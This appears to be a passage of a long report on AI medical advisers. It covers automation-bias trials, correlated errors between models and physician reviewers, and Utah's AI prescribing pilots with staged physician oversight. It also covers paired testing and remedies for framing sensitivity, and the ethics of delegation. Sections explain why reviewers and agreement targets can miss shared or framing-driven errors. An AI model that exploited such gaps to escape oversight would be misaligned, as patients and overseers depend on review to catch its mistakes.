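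### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers described it first in aviation and later in medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of it in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

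The physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Half of the recommendations in the flawed set had errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the drop on the flawed ones was about 28 points. Physicians could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

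However, every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of the help that good advice would have given. Physicians without it might also have scored around 73%, in which case the errors would have made the tool useless but not harmful.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to separating the two. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, while a computer randomly showed or hid the suggestions of an AI assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The assistant still ran when its suggestions were hidden. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the error in 55.8% of consultations with the suggestion visible and in 38.8%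 with it hidden. This 17-point difference suggests automation bias, but with so few cases it could be chance (p = 0.09).

The 38.8% is the more surprising figure because these doctors often made the same mistake as the assistant without seeing any suggestion. The researchers had chosen hard cases, where doctors and models are likely to be misled by the same symptoms.

### Trials in which doctors did better with a model

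In the same Spanish study, the assistant improved the doctors' results overall. The correct diagnosis was among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because doctors can normally look things up and the unassisted doctors in the study could not. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

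Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a similar gain with a different method. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a model's answers with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse. The study had no randomized comparison group, but the model was right on all 110 answers that physicians corrected, so the improvement came from the advice and not just from a second look.

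The citations could help physicians or mislead them. When a physician had started with the right answer and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. A careful reviewer should check the sources, but here a source that appeared to support a wrong answer was often enough to persuade the physician.

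The model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer than they did by reviewing them. They were right in 31 of the 92 cases where the model was wrong, but wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right. This doesn't mean that a clinic should drop the reviewer, because the questions came from multiple-choice tests, on which models do well, and catching one model error may matter more than rejecting several right answers.

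*AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomized trials with similar results. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses. In their later trial, physicians with access to it made better treatment decisions but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion, but physicians working with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

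Better information about when to doubt the model can help reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three models of different families and shown with a traffic light. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

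The traffic light probably works best on errors like the planted ones, since there is no particular reason to expect the three rating models to share them. It would be less useful against a framing effect. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the loss wording raised the average risk rating of all seven models, so three rating models given the same loss-worded question could well approve an overcautious answer and show the doctor a green light.

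Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions came from a simulated system, not a language model, and the first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it.

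### Why one answer can't reveal a framing effect

The planted errors in these trials were wrong diagnoses or wrong ratings, which a doctor can recognize from a single case. A framing effect is harder to see because it is a difference between two answers, and the reviewer has only one.

Suppose a patient writes that an operation has a 40% chance of failing, and the model advises against it. The reviewer confirms the figure, agrees that the risk is serious and approves the advice. At another clinic, a patient with the same condition and odds writes that the operation has a 60% chance of success. The model expresses uncertainty and suggests a second opinion, and the reviewer there approves that too. Both answers are defensible, so neither reviewer has made a mistake. But each reviewer saw only one answer, so neither could notice that the patients got different advice because they phrased the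 same odds differently.

This is the typical case. When the wording changed the recommendation in Zhang and colleagues' test, one of the two answers was almost always "uncertain", which a reviewer would seldom have grounds to reject. The models were also more confident under the loss wording, so the reviewer at the first clinic may see an especially firm "no" and take its firmness as a sign of good reasons.

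A reviewer who sees hundreds of cases is not much more likely to notice that the advice depends on how the patient phrased the risk. Real patients always differ in age, health or circumstances, and those differences can usually explain any difference in the advice. Someone could look for the pattern by sorting thousands of records by phrasing, but that would require a statistical study rather than a case review.

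Reviewers can also restate the odds both ways for themselves. This may steady their judgment, but it doesn't show them how the model would have answered the other wording. To find that out, someone has to give the model both wordings, as in paired testing.

A reviewer can still catch errors that are visible in a single case. A doctor can notice that the advice ignores an allergy, that the model has invented an explanation for a finding that doesn't fit, or that a patient with signs of ketoacidosis should not wait 48 hours.

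### When the model and the reviewer make the same mistakes

How much a second check reduces errors depends on whether the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's. If each is wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. But a framed question affects both, because a reviewer who reads the patient's message gets the same wording as the model. In McNeil and colleagues' lung cancer study, physicians, like patients, favored surgery more when they read survival figures instead of mortality figures.

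The effect of shared error is easy to calculate. If p is the error rate of both the model and the reviewer, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

chance that both are wrong = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the result for independent errors. The second is the covariance, which measures how much more often the errors coincide than they would by chance. It equals the correlation times the product of the two standard deviations, each of which is √(p(1 − p)). With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

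The table uses the same error rate of 10%. The last column assumes that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

| Correlation | Both wrong | Share of the model's errors that the reviewer catches | Model and reviewer agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.15 | 2.35% | 76.5% | 84.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% | 91% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 100% |

The correlation of 0.5 is only an assumption for illustration, but Chanda and colleagues' counts make it possible to work out a real one.

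| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before seeing the advice, model right | 473 | 171 |
| Before seeing the advice, model wrong | 48 | 44 |
| After seeing the advice, model right | 577 | 67 |
| After seeing the advice, model wrong | 31 | 61 |

The physicians were wrong in 29.2% of cases before they saw the model's advice, and the model was wrong in 12.5%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 27 cases. Both were wrong in 44, which gives a correlation of about 0.15. (When the error rates differ, the covariance is ρ times the product of two different standard deviations.) After the physicians saw the advice, the same calculation gives about 0.49, almost exactly the assumed value.

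Part of that rise is welcome, because the physicians also adopted many correct answers, which removed errors that only they had made. The harmful part is the increase in shared errors from 44 to 61, which happened even though the physicians had written down their own answer first. A busy reviewer would rarely do that.

These correlations come from one set of dermatology questions and one model, Llama-4 Scout, and they describe wrong answers in general. None of these studies measured how often a doctor and a model shift together when a risk is reworded, which is the correlation that matters most for framing. That correlation could be higher than 0.15 even before the doctor sees the advice, since both respond to the same phrase, or lower if doctors rely mainly on the medical record.

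### The Utah acne pilot

Utah has approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Physicians review its prescriptions in three stages (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. (Accounts differ on whether the 500 include the first 100.) After that, physicians review a sample every week. The pilot runs until October 5, 2027.

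In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription after seeing that the photo shows something other than acne, that the acne is too severe for the program, or that a cream is unsuitable for the patient. In the second stage, the physician can notice the same errors, but only after the patient has the prescription. The weekly sample will miss most rare errors, though it should reveal a sudden rise in common ones.

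If physicians reviewed 500 decisions and found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors that they could recognize might still be as high as 0.6%, or about one patient in 170 (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). That figure doesn't include errors that the physicians share with the system. Both may be working from the same photo and form, so a poor photo could mislead both.

None of the three stages would reveal a framing effect. Suppose two creams are both acceptable for mild acne, and the system picks the stronger one whenever patients describe how much of their skin is still affected instead of how much has cleared. A physician would approve every prescription. Reviewing 5,000 cases instead of 500 wouldn't reveal the effect either, because each patient describes their skin only once.

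The system's design protects patients better than the physicians' review does. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments, and it uses facial images and structured clinical data, so patients have little room to phrase a risk in their own words. The wording of the form could still influence what patients enter, but every patient reads the same form. The physicians' review would protect patients much less if they could describe their problem freely.

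Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. Other Utah pilots also rely on agreement. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the company Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions, must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests (at most 4 disagreements) and more than 99% on the next 1,000 (at most 9).

High agreement is reassuring only if the physicians' errors are largely independent of the system's. In the calculation above, raising the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.5 increases agreement from 82% to 91%, but it also increases the share of cases where both are wrong from 1% to 5.5%. So a program could move closer to its target because its reviewers had started to trust the system too much.

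Results from the pilot by Doctronic, another company that renews prescriptions, have the same weakness. Slides from the State of Utah report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is a sensible standard for accuracy, but clinicians can also agree because they all read the same account of a case and it biased them in the same way. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review.

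Independent auditors could do more than repeat the physicians' work. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla* (2026) allows Nolla to share de-identified patient data with state-approved auditors for statistical validation. Auditors with many records could check whether similar patients got different treatments. If they also had access to the system itself, they could enter the same patient twice, changing only the description.

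## Testing a system for framing sensitivity and reducing it

Any deployer (the organization that puts a system to use) can test for framing sensitivity before releasing the system to the public, by entering the same patient twice and changing only the description. This requires no special access. A published score for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because the deployer's own instructions, forms and answer options also affect the advice.

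### A test a deployer can run

1. Collect real questions, perhaps 50 to 200, and remove identifying details. Include some with a low chance of success, where wording mattered most in Zhang and colleagues' test. Include both yes-or-no questions and choices between options, since loss wording can push the two in opposite directions. Keep a few questions aside for developing a remedy. Zhang and colleagues used 8 situations for development and measured their remedies on 32 others.

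2. Write each question in a gain wording and a loss wording, and change nothing else. "A 60% chance of recovery" pairs with "a 40% chance of not recovering". It doesn't pair with "a 40% chance of getting worse", because some patients stay the same.

3. Have two people check that each pair describes the same decision, facts and consequences, and that neither version sounds more alarming for some other reason. This step catches real mistakes. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, had a language model reverse the yes-or-no questions in a benchmark and then inspected the results by hand. In one of their published examples, about a security clearance, "good character references" still became "poor character references", which is a different fact.

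4. Ask each wording at least three times, in new conversations and with the settings that real users get. The repeats give a baseline for ordinary variation. Zhang and colleagues' models sometimes changed their answers between repeats even with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to 0.

5. Count every change between "yes", "no" and "uncertain", count reversals separately, and note the direction of each change. *Framing Matters* (2026), which proposes value alignment as a remedy for framing sensitivity, measures it mainly on decisions with two options. A test like that can't detect moves to and from "uncertain", which made up nearly all the changes Zhang and colleagues found. If other software uses the system's scores, log those as well, since Imperatrice and colleagues found that they can shift while the choice stays the same.

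6. Set the tolerance in writing before the main run. Besides their 10-point limit for a small gap, Chandramouli and Gernand defined a "swayed" result, meaning a gap of at least 10 points whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, and called anything else "inconclusive". The "inconclusive" label prevents a small test from passing a system just because it was too small to find a problem.

7. Repeat the test after every change to the model, the instructions or the form. A model's name may not identify its version. Chandramouli and Gernand requested GPT-4.1 by its general name and recorded the dated version that answered, and a deployer should do the same.

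### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a hospital runs a chatbot that advises patients on knee operations. If the chatbot answers "no", the enquiry ends, and if it answers "uncertain", the patient gets a call with a nurse. Staff write 50 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair worded as a gain and the other as a loss. They ask each question three times, which gives 300 answers. The three answers to each question allow three comparisons between repeats, and each pair allows nine comparisons between a gain answer and a loss answer.

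| Comparison | Number | Different recommendation | Flipped between yes and no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same wording, asked again | 300 | 24 (8%) | 0 (0%) |
| Gain wording against loss wording | 450 | 117 (26%) | 9 (2%) |

The effect of the wording is the excess over the baseline, 26% − 8% = 18 points. To see why subtraction works, let p be the chance that the chatbot gives a particular answer to the gain wording and q the chance that it gives that answer to the loss wording. Then, for one question,

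disagreement between wordings − average disagreement within a wording = ½ × the sum of (p − q)² over the three answers

The result is zero only if each answer is equally common under both wordings. A chatbot that ignores the wording has an expected excess of zero, however much its answers vary.

The formula does not show which way each answer changed, so the staff count that too. In 96 of the 117 changes, the loss wording produced the more cautious answer.

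The nine comparisons from one pair are not independent, so the confidence interval should come from resampling whole questions. If the hospital had set its tolerance at 5 points, the chatbot would fail with an interval from 8 to 28 points. An interval from 2 to 12 would be inconclusive, and the hospital would need more questions. Asking the same 50 questions more often would help much less, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between questions.

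### Stating both chances

The most effective remedy in Zhang and colleagues' test changes the question and leaves the model alone. Probability canonicalization rewrites a question so that the chance of success and the chance of failure are both stated before the model answers. Here is how it would work for a patient considering a knee operation:

| | What the model receives |
| --- | --- |
| Gain wording, before | I'm thinking of having a knee operation. There is a 60% chance that it will work. What should I do? |
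| Loss wording, before | I'm thinking of having a knee operation. There is a 40% chance that it won't work. What should I do? |
| Either wording, after | I'm thinking of having a knee operation. The chance that it will work is 60%, and the chance that it won't is 40%. What should I do? |

Zhang and colleagues compared this with frame-robust prompting, their term for putting an instruction at the top of the prompt. The instruction was to work out both probabilities, base the advice on them and on the facts, and say if any necessary information was missing. They tested both remedies on the conversational prompts and the three models from their repeat test, with 1,152 pairs of answers per condition.

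| Prompt | Recommendation changed | Flipped between yes and no | Rise in risk rating under loss wording | Average difference in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No remedy | 34.2% | 0.52% | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Instruction to look past the wording | 22.8% | 1.56% | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Both chances stated | 6.7% | 0.35% | −0.01 | 0.15 |

With both chances stated, the rate of change fell to 6.7%, about the same as the 7.1% for repeats of the same question. This is almost guaranteed, because the rewriting turns both wordings into the same sentence before they reach the model, leaving only ordinary variation. The result therefore does not show that the model has become less sensitive to wording.

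The instruction probably worked less well because it leaves the original sentence in place and relies on the model to correct for it. Flips between yes and no rose from about 6 to about 18 of the 1,152 pairs, although Zhang and colleagues don't consider this a reliable increase.

The combined sentence names success first, and a version that named failure first might lead to different advice. This wouldn't make the advice inconsistent between patients, since the same version would be used for all of them. But it could make all the advice slightly too bold or too cautious, so a deployer should test both orders.

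Rewriting can also remove the information that Sher and McKenzie find in a speaker's choice of words. This loss matters most when the patient is repeating what a surgeon said.

### Questions with nothing to rewrite

Canonicalization needs a stated probability and a clear complement, meaning one other outcome that covers all remaining cases. Zhang and colleagues built both into their prompts, so their test doesn't show how well software would find them in real messages.

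Many questions contain no number, so canonicalization can't help with them without making up a probability. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) tested medical questions of this kind, such as whether treatment after surgery works for womb cancer. Framing significantly affected the answers to both technical and plain-language questions, and the estimated effect was larger in multi-turn conversations than in single questions.

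Other messages contain a number without a useful complement. An operation might cure 60% of patients, leave 30% unchanged and make 10% worse. "A 40% chance of no cure" is correct, but it hides the 10% chance of getting worse, which the patient most needs to know. A more serious error is possible with a drug that "cuts the risk of stroke by 40%", because software could turn this into a 60% chance of having a stroke. The rewriting step should leave a message unchanged when it can't identify the outcomes, and ask the patient to confirm any rewritten version.

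### Making the model consider the opposite wording

In Lim and colleagues' method, the model answers the question, rewrites the question in the opposite wording, writes a short guideline for answering both versions consistently, and then revises its answer. The method takes four calls to the model for each question and doesn't need a probability.

The method was designed for social bias, not advice about risk, and was tested on eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On one benchmark, it cut the gap in bias between positive and negative wordings by 92%. In the benchmark's questions, a model must say, for example, whether a man or a woman behaved irrationally at a party when the text doesn't reveal the answer. The correct reply is always "unknown", and the method's instructions call for a guideline that recommends that kind of reply when evidence is lacking.

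Much of the gain may therefore come from steering the models towards "unknown" rather than from the opposite wording. For Llama 3.1 8B on questions about disability, simply asking the model to check its answer for bias cut the gap from 12.3 points to 2.1, while the full method cut it to 0.2.

The method did less well on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve an insurance claim. The measure there is how much the difference in treatment between women and men depends on the wording. On average, this dependence fell from 0.168 to 0.075, but it grew in three of the eight models. Most of the improvement came from one model, Qwen2.5 7B. Among the other seven, the average fell only from 0.080 to 0.070.

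In a system that gives advice, the same kind of guideline could make answers consistent by turning most of them into "uncertain". A simpler way to use the opposite wording is to ask the model both versions and send the case to a reviewer if the answers differ. At the rates in Zhang and colleagues' conversational test, about a third of cases would go to a reviewer, some only because of ordinary variation in the answers.

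### Steering the model's internal activity

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tried to reduce bias inside the model. They compared its internal activity on prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut, such as trusting whatever comes to mind easily, with its activity on prompts that discouraged it. The average difference gives a direction v, and steering subtracts a multiple of it while the model works on an answer:

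new activity = old activity − α × v

A larger α means stronger steering. At the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32% in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

Steering reduced Qwen's general ability much more than Llama's. Llama lost less than 1 point on average across 25 tests of general ability. Qwen lost 19.0 points when Huang and colleagues steered it against judgment biases such as anchoring, and 10.8 points when they steered it against biases in processing information, such as favoring whichever option comes first. For a hospital, a 19-point drop in ability could easily outweigh the benefit of less anchoring.

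The reason steering works is also somewhat uncertain. Random directions reduced the biases too, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. Pushing the model in almost any direction may be enough to disturb a biased answer, which would also help explain the damage to Qwen. Huang and colleagues report results for broad families of biases, not specifically for gain and loss wordings, so the effect on framing is unknown.

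Adding a debiasing instruction to the prompt took fewer resources than steering, but its results were just as uneven. The instruction greatly reduced the tendency to pick the first option but lowered accuracy on judgment tasks by 4.4 points. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which most deployers of commercial models don't have.

### Training for the same answer

A developer can instead train a model to answer equivalent prompts alike. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) gave a model each question in 4 to 15 phrasings and treated the majority answer as correct, without checking whether it was. They skipped questions that had no majority answer. They then trained the model to give the majority answer to every phrasing, and to make its responses to phrasings where it was less confident more like its responses to those where it was most confident.

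Across 11 language tasks, the method raised agreement between phrasings in Qwen2.5 3B by an average of 11.6 points. It also raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, by 8.9 points. In Llama 3.2 3B, agreement rose by 14.2 points and F1 by 8.0. Most of the gain in Qwen also carried over to tasks it was not trained on, with higher agreement in 64 of 80 combinations of training task and test task.

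The majority is sometimes wrong, however, and then the training teaches the error. In three cases, agreement rose while accuracy fell:

| Model and task | Agreement, before and after | F1 score, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, working out what a pronoun refers to | 74.3% → 75.2% | 42.4 → 41.7 |
| Qwen, comparing a word's meaning in two sentences | 85.0% → 87.0% | 11.5 → 10.0 |
| Llama, comparing a word's meaning in two sentences | 59.5% → 65.1% | 35.4 → 29.8 |

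These were small models choosing from fixed answers, and the phrasings were different templates for the same task, not gain and loss wordings. Majority voting would also work poorly for framing. If a developer wrote equal numbers of gain and loss wordings, and the model answered "uncertain" to every gain wording and "no" to every loss wording, the vote would be tied. The training would then skip the questions where wording changes the advice. If there were more loss wordings than gain wordings, the model would learn the cautious answer, "no", only because the developer had written more prompts that produced it.

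### Choosing a reasoning model

Switching to a reasoning model is the easiest change for many deployers, but only a partial remedy. It should help most with questions that a calculation can settle, like Ge and colleagues' lottery questions, and less with open questions about an operation or a lawsuit.

More reasoning may not help either. Kraishan raised the limit on how much the models could reason before answering, and no model's bias reliably shrank as it reasoned more. The limit also did not reliably control how much the models reasoned. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning at all three settings above zero, while DeepSeek-R1 went over the lowest limit in 79% of calls. A deployer should log how much reasoning the model actually does instead of relying on the setting.

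Adding one line to the prompt reduced anchoring more than extra thinking did. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell on all five test questions, though with so few questions this could be chance (p = 0.057). Like canonicalization, this instruction sets out the relevant figures before the model answers.

Asking a conversational model to show its working is not equivalent to training it to reason. Ge and colleagues found that asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to choosing by expected payoff, but asking for a longer mathematical one often undid some of that gain.

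### Consistent advice can be consistently wrong

Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can give stable but inappropriate advice. A chatbot that answered "uncertain" to every question would pass any test of framing sensitivity.

A remedy can make the advice worse even if it makes the answers agree. Suppose that in the invented hospital example, surgeons would recommend the operation in 8 of the 50 cases. Before the remedy, patients who used the gain wording in those 8 cases got "uncertain" and a call with a nurse, while those who used the loss wording got "no". If the chatbot answers "no" to both wordings once both chances are stated, the disagreement disappears, but none of these patients gets the call. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were right, only whether they agreed, so we can't rule out this effect from their results.

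Testing the quality of the chatbot's advice requires questions that have a defensible answer. Most of Zhang and colleagues' situations don't, because they leave out how much the person stands to gain or lose and what the person cares about. The hospital would need complete cases that include the patient's symptoms, alternatives and priorities. It would also need a panel of surgeons to decide which recommendations are acceptable before seeing what the chatbot advises. "Uncertain" should count as acceptable only where the surgeons would also hesitate.

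The staff would then score the gain-worded, loss-worded and rewritten versions separately, and record whether the errors were too cautious or too bold. They should also check the chatbot's stated confidence against how often it is right, and later compare its advice with how patients fared. The hospital should adopt the rewriting only if the advice becomes more consistent and the surgeons find it acceptable at least as often as before.

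## Whether it is acceptable to delegate decisions to a framing-sensitive adviser

Even the best remedies don't help with every question, so a hospital may have to decide whether to use an adviser it knows is sensitive to framing. Accuracy, fairness between patients, and each patient's right to decide all matter to that decision.

### When different words might justify different advice

The simplest argument against such an adviser rests on description invariance:

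1. Equivalent descriptions of a decision give the same reasons for and against each option.
2. Advice should depend only on those reasons.
3. So advice should not change between equivalent descriptions.

Tversky and Kahneman thought this principle so basic that theories of choice usually assume it without stating it, as Sher and McKenzie recount in *Framing Effects*. But it has critics, and a good way to test their objections is to consider wording that nobody chose for the patient in question. Suppose a hospital's software has a field labeled "Chance of non-recovery (%)". A programmer named the field years ago, staff enter 40 for a knee patient, and the software pastes the label and the number into the model's prompt. At another hospital, the field is labeled "Chance of recovery (%)" and staff enter 60.

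One objection is that logically equivalent descriptions can give different reasons for a decision. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, distinguish logical equivalence, where each description follows from the other, from information equivalence, where a listener also learns the same thing from either. In one of their experiments, people describing a research team's record to a manager were more likely to mention successes if the team was strong. A manager who gives more money to a team with "30 successes out of 50" than to one with "20 failures out of 50" is therefore using real information about the team's strength.

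The label on the form appears whether or not the treatment is better than usual, so it is not evidence that the treatment is better. A surgeon's mention of survival could be, since surgeons may mention it more often for better treatments. If the initial probability that the treatment is better than usual is one half, Bayes' rule leaves it unchanged after someone reads the form: 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, agree that wording carries no information when an experimenter assigns it at random.

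A model can't easily distinguish a label pasted into a form from a phrase that a person chose, so it may treat the label's wording as a hint, which makes sense in conversation but not in a form. The deployer knows where the words came from and can remove the false hint by stating the chances of both success and failure.

Adding the usual success rate for the operation might help too. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people valued a basketball player more if he "made 40% of his shots" than if he "missed 60%". The difference was much smaller among people who knew the sport well, presumably because they didn't have to guess how many shots a typical player makes. On a medical question, these basketball experts were as sensitive to wording as everyone else.

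Information leakage is a weaker defense when the choice is between a sure thing and a gamble. The gain wording describes both options as gains, so a listener would need a reason to think it favors one of them. McKenzie and colleagues say nobody has established such a reason, though they mention some suggestive findings.

The psychologist David Mandel raised a different objection in 2014. He argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which would make the sure option actually better in the gain version. With the usual wording, 58% of his participants chose the sure option in the gain version and 26% in the loss version. With "exactly" added, the figures were 59% and 43%. The bloggers at Data Colada, who write about research methods, point out that this narrowing could be due to chance (p = 0.29). They repeated the study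 with about 98 people per condition, compared with Mandel's 38, and still found a strong framing effect with "exactly". Mandel has published a reply. His objection is even weaker against the form, because 40 in a percentage field is hard to read as "at least 40".

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that some frame-dependent choices are rational. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate the kind of conflict he means with Sartre's story of a student who can't decide whether to leave and fight the Nazis or stay and support his mother. Thinking of the choice as a duty to society and then as a duty to a parent brings out two real reasons, and Bermúdez holds that a rational person should be able to see it both ways. *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (2022) replies that the people in his examples know that both descriptions fit the same outcome, which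 undermines the idea that their preferences are about the descriptions. Even if Bermúdez is right, rewording "chance of recovery" as "chance of non-recovery" doesn't bring out another value.

### When neither option is best

McKenzie and colleagues also have a simpler defense, which is that a person's values may be too vague to make one option best. Suppose a patient cares between two and three times as much about mobility as about comfort, and can't be more exact. Surgery scores 5 for mobility and 5 for comfort, and physiotherapy scores 4 and 7.5. (The numbers come from an abstract example of theirs.)

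| Weight on mobility | Surgery | Physiotherapy | Better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 × 5 + 5 = 15 | 2 × 4 + 7.5 = 15.5 | Physiotherapy |
| 3 | 3 × 5 + 5 = 20 | 3 × 4 + 7.5 = 19.5 | Surgery |

Surgery and physiotherapy are both defensible recommendations for this patient, so an adviser that switches between them when the wording changes has not made a mistake either time, even if the wording came from a form.

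However, this excuses only a switch between two definite recommendations. Nearly all the changes in Zhang and colleagues' test were to or from "uncertain", which is itself a judgment about how strong the reasons are. If the patient's values and the facts leave the choice open, a firm "no" is overconfident, and if they settle it against the operation, "uncertain" is too weak. The reasons are the same under both wordings, so at least one of the two answers misjudges them.

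Vague values also don't excuse inconsistent advice to the same client over time. McKenzie and colleagues accept that choices that are harmless on their own can combine badly, as they did for the 73% of people in the 1981 experiment who picked the worse pair of gambles. A saver who asks one chatbot about a possible gain this week and a possible loss next week could end up with a similarly bad combination.

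### Two patients, same facts, different advice

The equal-treatment argument is about how one patient fares compared with another:

1. People in the same situation should get the same advice unless they differ in some relevant way.
2. Writing "survival" instead of "mortality" is not a relevant difference.
3. So it is unfair if they get different advice because of that word.

If the wording varies by chance, every patient runs the same risk of getting the less helpful answer. A hospital can't defend this as a fair lottery, because lotteries can be a fair way to share something scarce, such as places in a drug trial, and consistent advice isn't scarce. A patient who gets the less helpful answer can complain of poor quality, but not of discrimination, since everyone's interests counted equally.

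That changes if some groups use one wording more than others. Take two groups of patients with the same medical facts, and suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of one group and 40% of the other use the loss wording. The model answers "no" to 50% of loss-worded questions and 20% of gain-worded ones. The first group gets a "no" in 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41% of cases, and the second in 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%. In general,

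gap between the groups = difference in their use of loss wording × effect of loss wording on the advice

Here the gap is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points. It arises even though the model treats everyone the same way and has no information about which group a patient belongs to. The hospital has little control over how patients write, but it can bring the second factor close to zero by stating both chances.

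It seems to be an open question whether education affects how people describe a risk to a chatbot. Education could also matter because someone who has heard of framing effects can ask the question under both framings and compare the answers.

The language of the prompt may also matter, though there is little evidence. In Payne's border dispute, the models chose to negotiate, the safest option, in 67.5% of English runs and 40.0% of French runs under the gain wording, and in 25.2% and 24.8% under the loss wording. So the French advice changed less between wordings, but it was riskier under the gain wording. A hospital that compared gain and loss wordings only within each language could miss a difference like this. However, one translated story is weak evidence about French in general.

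To find out which group is worse off, the hospital would have to compare both groups' advice with what its surgeons would recommend. A gap between the groups is not enough to settle this, because more cautious advice is not always worse.

### People are framing-sensitive too

Someone has to advise the patient, and doctors are also sensitive to framing. One argument for delegating is that if a model is right more often than a doctor, patients are better off with the model, even though framing affects its advice.

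Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a panel of AI "doctors" that propose diagnoses, debate them and order tests, weighing each test's expected value against its cost. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Park (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, adds that there were 304 very hard cases and that physicians without references were right in 22% of them.

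The comparison somewhat favors the system. Park cites TechCrunch's point that the physicians were internists and generalists, whereas a hospital would normally give such cases to specialists or a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

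Even so, framing alone could hardly close a gap of 47 points. In Zhang and colleagues' test, rewording changed about a third of answers on average. If it changed a third of the system's answers, and every change turned a right answer into a wrong one, the system's accuracy would fall to about 50%, still well above 36%.

The bigger problem is that diagnosing a patient is a different task from advising on treatment. A hard case has a correct diagnosis, but the decision whether to operate also depends on what the patient wants, and that is where wording can have the most influence. An 83% score on diagnosis doesn't show that a system would give better or more consistent advice about treatment.

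The argument also overlooks that the hospital could keep the framing-sensitive model and state the chances of both the good and the bad outcome. Even if the model beats the doctor without this change, that is no reason to skip an easy improvement.

### One error, many patients

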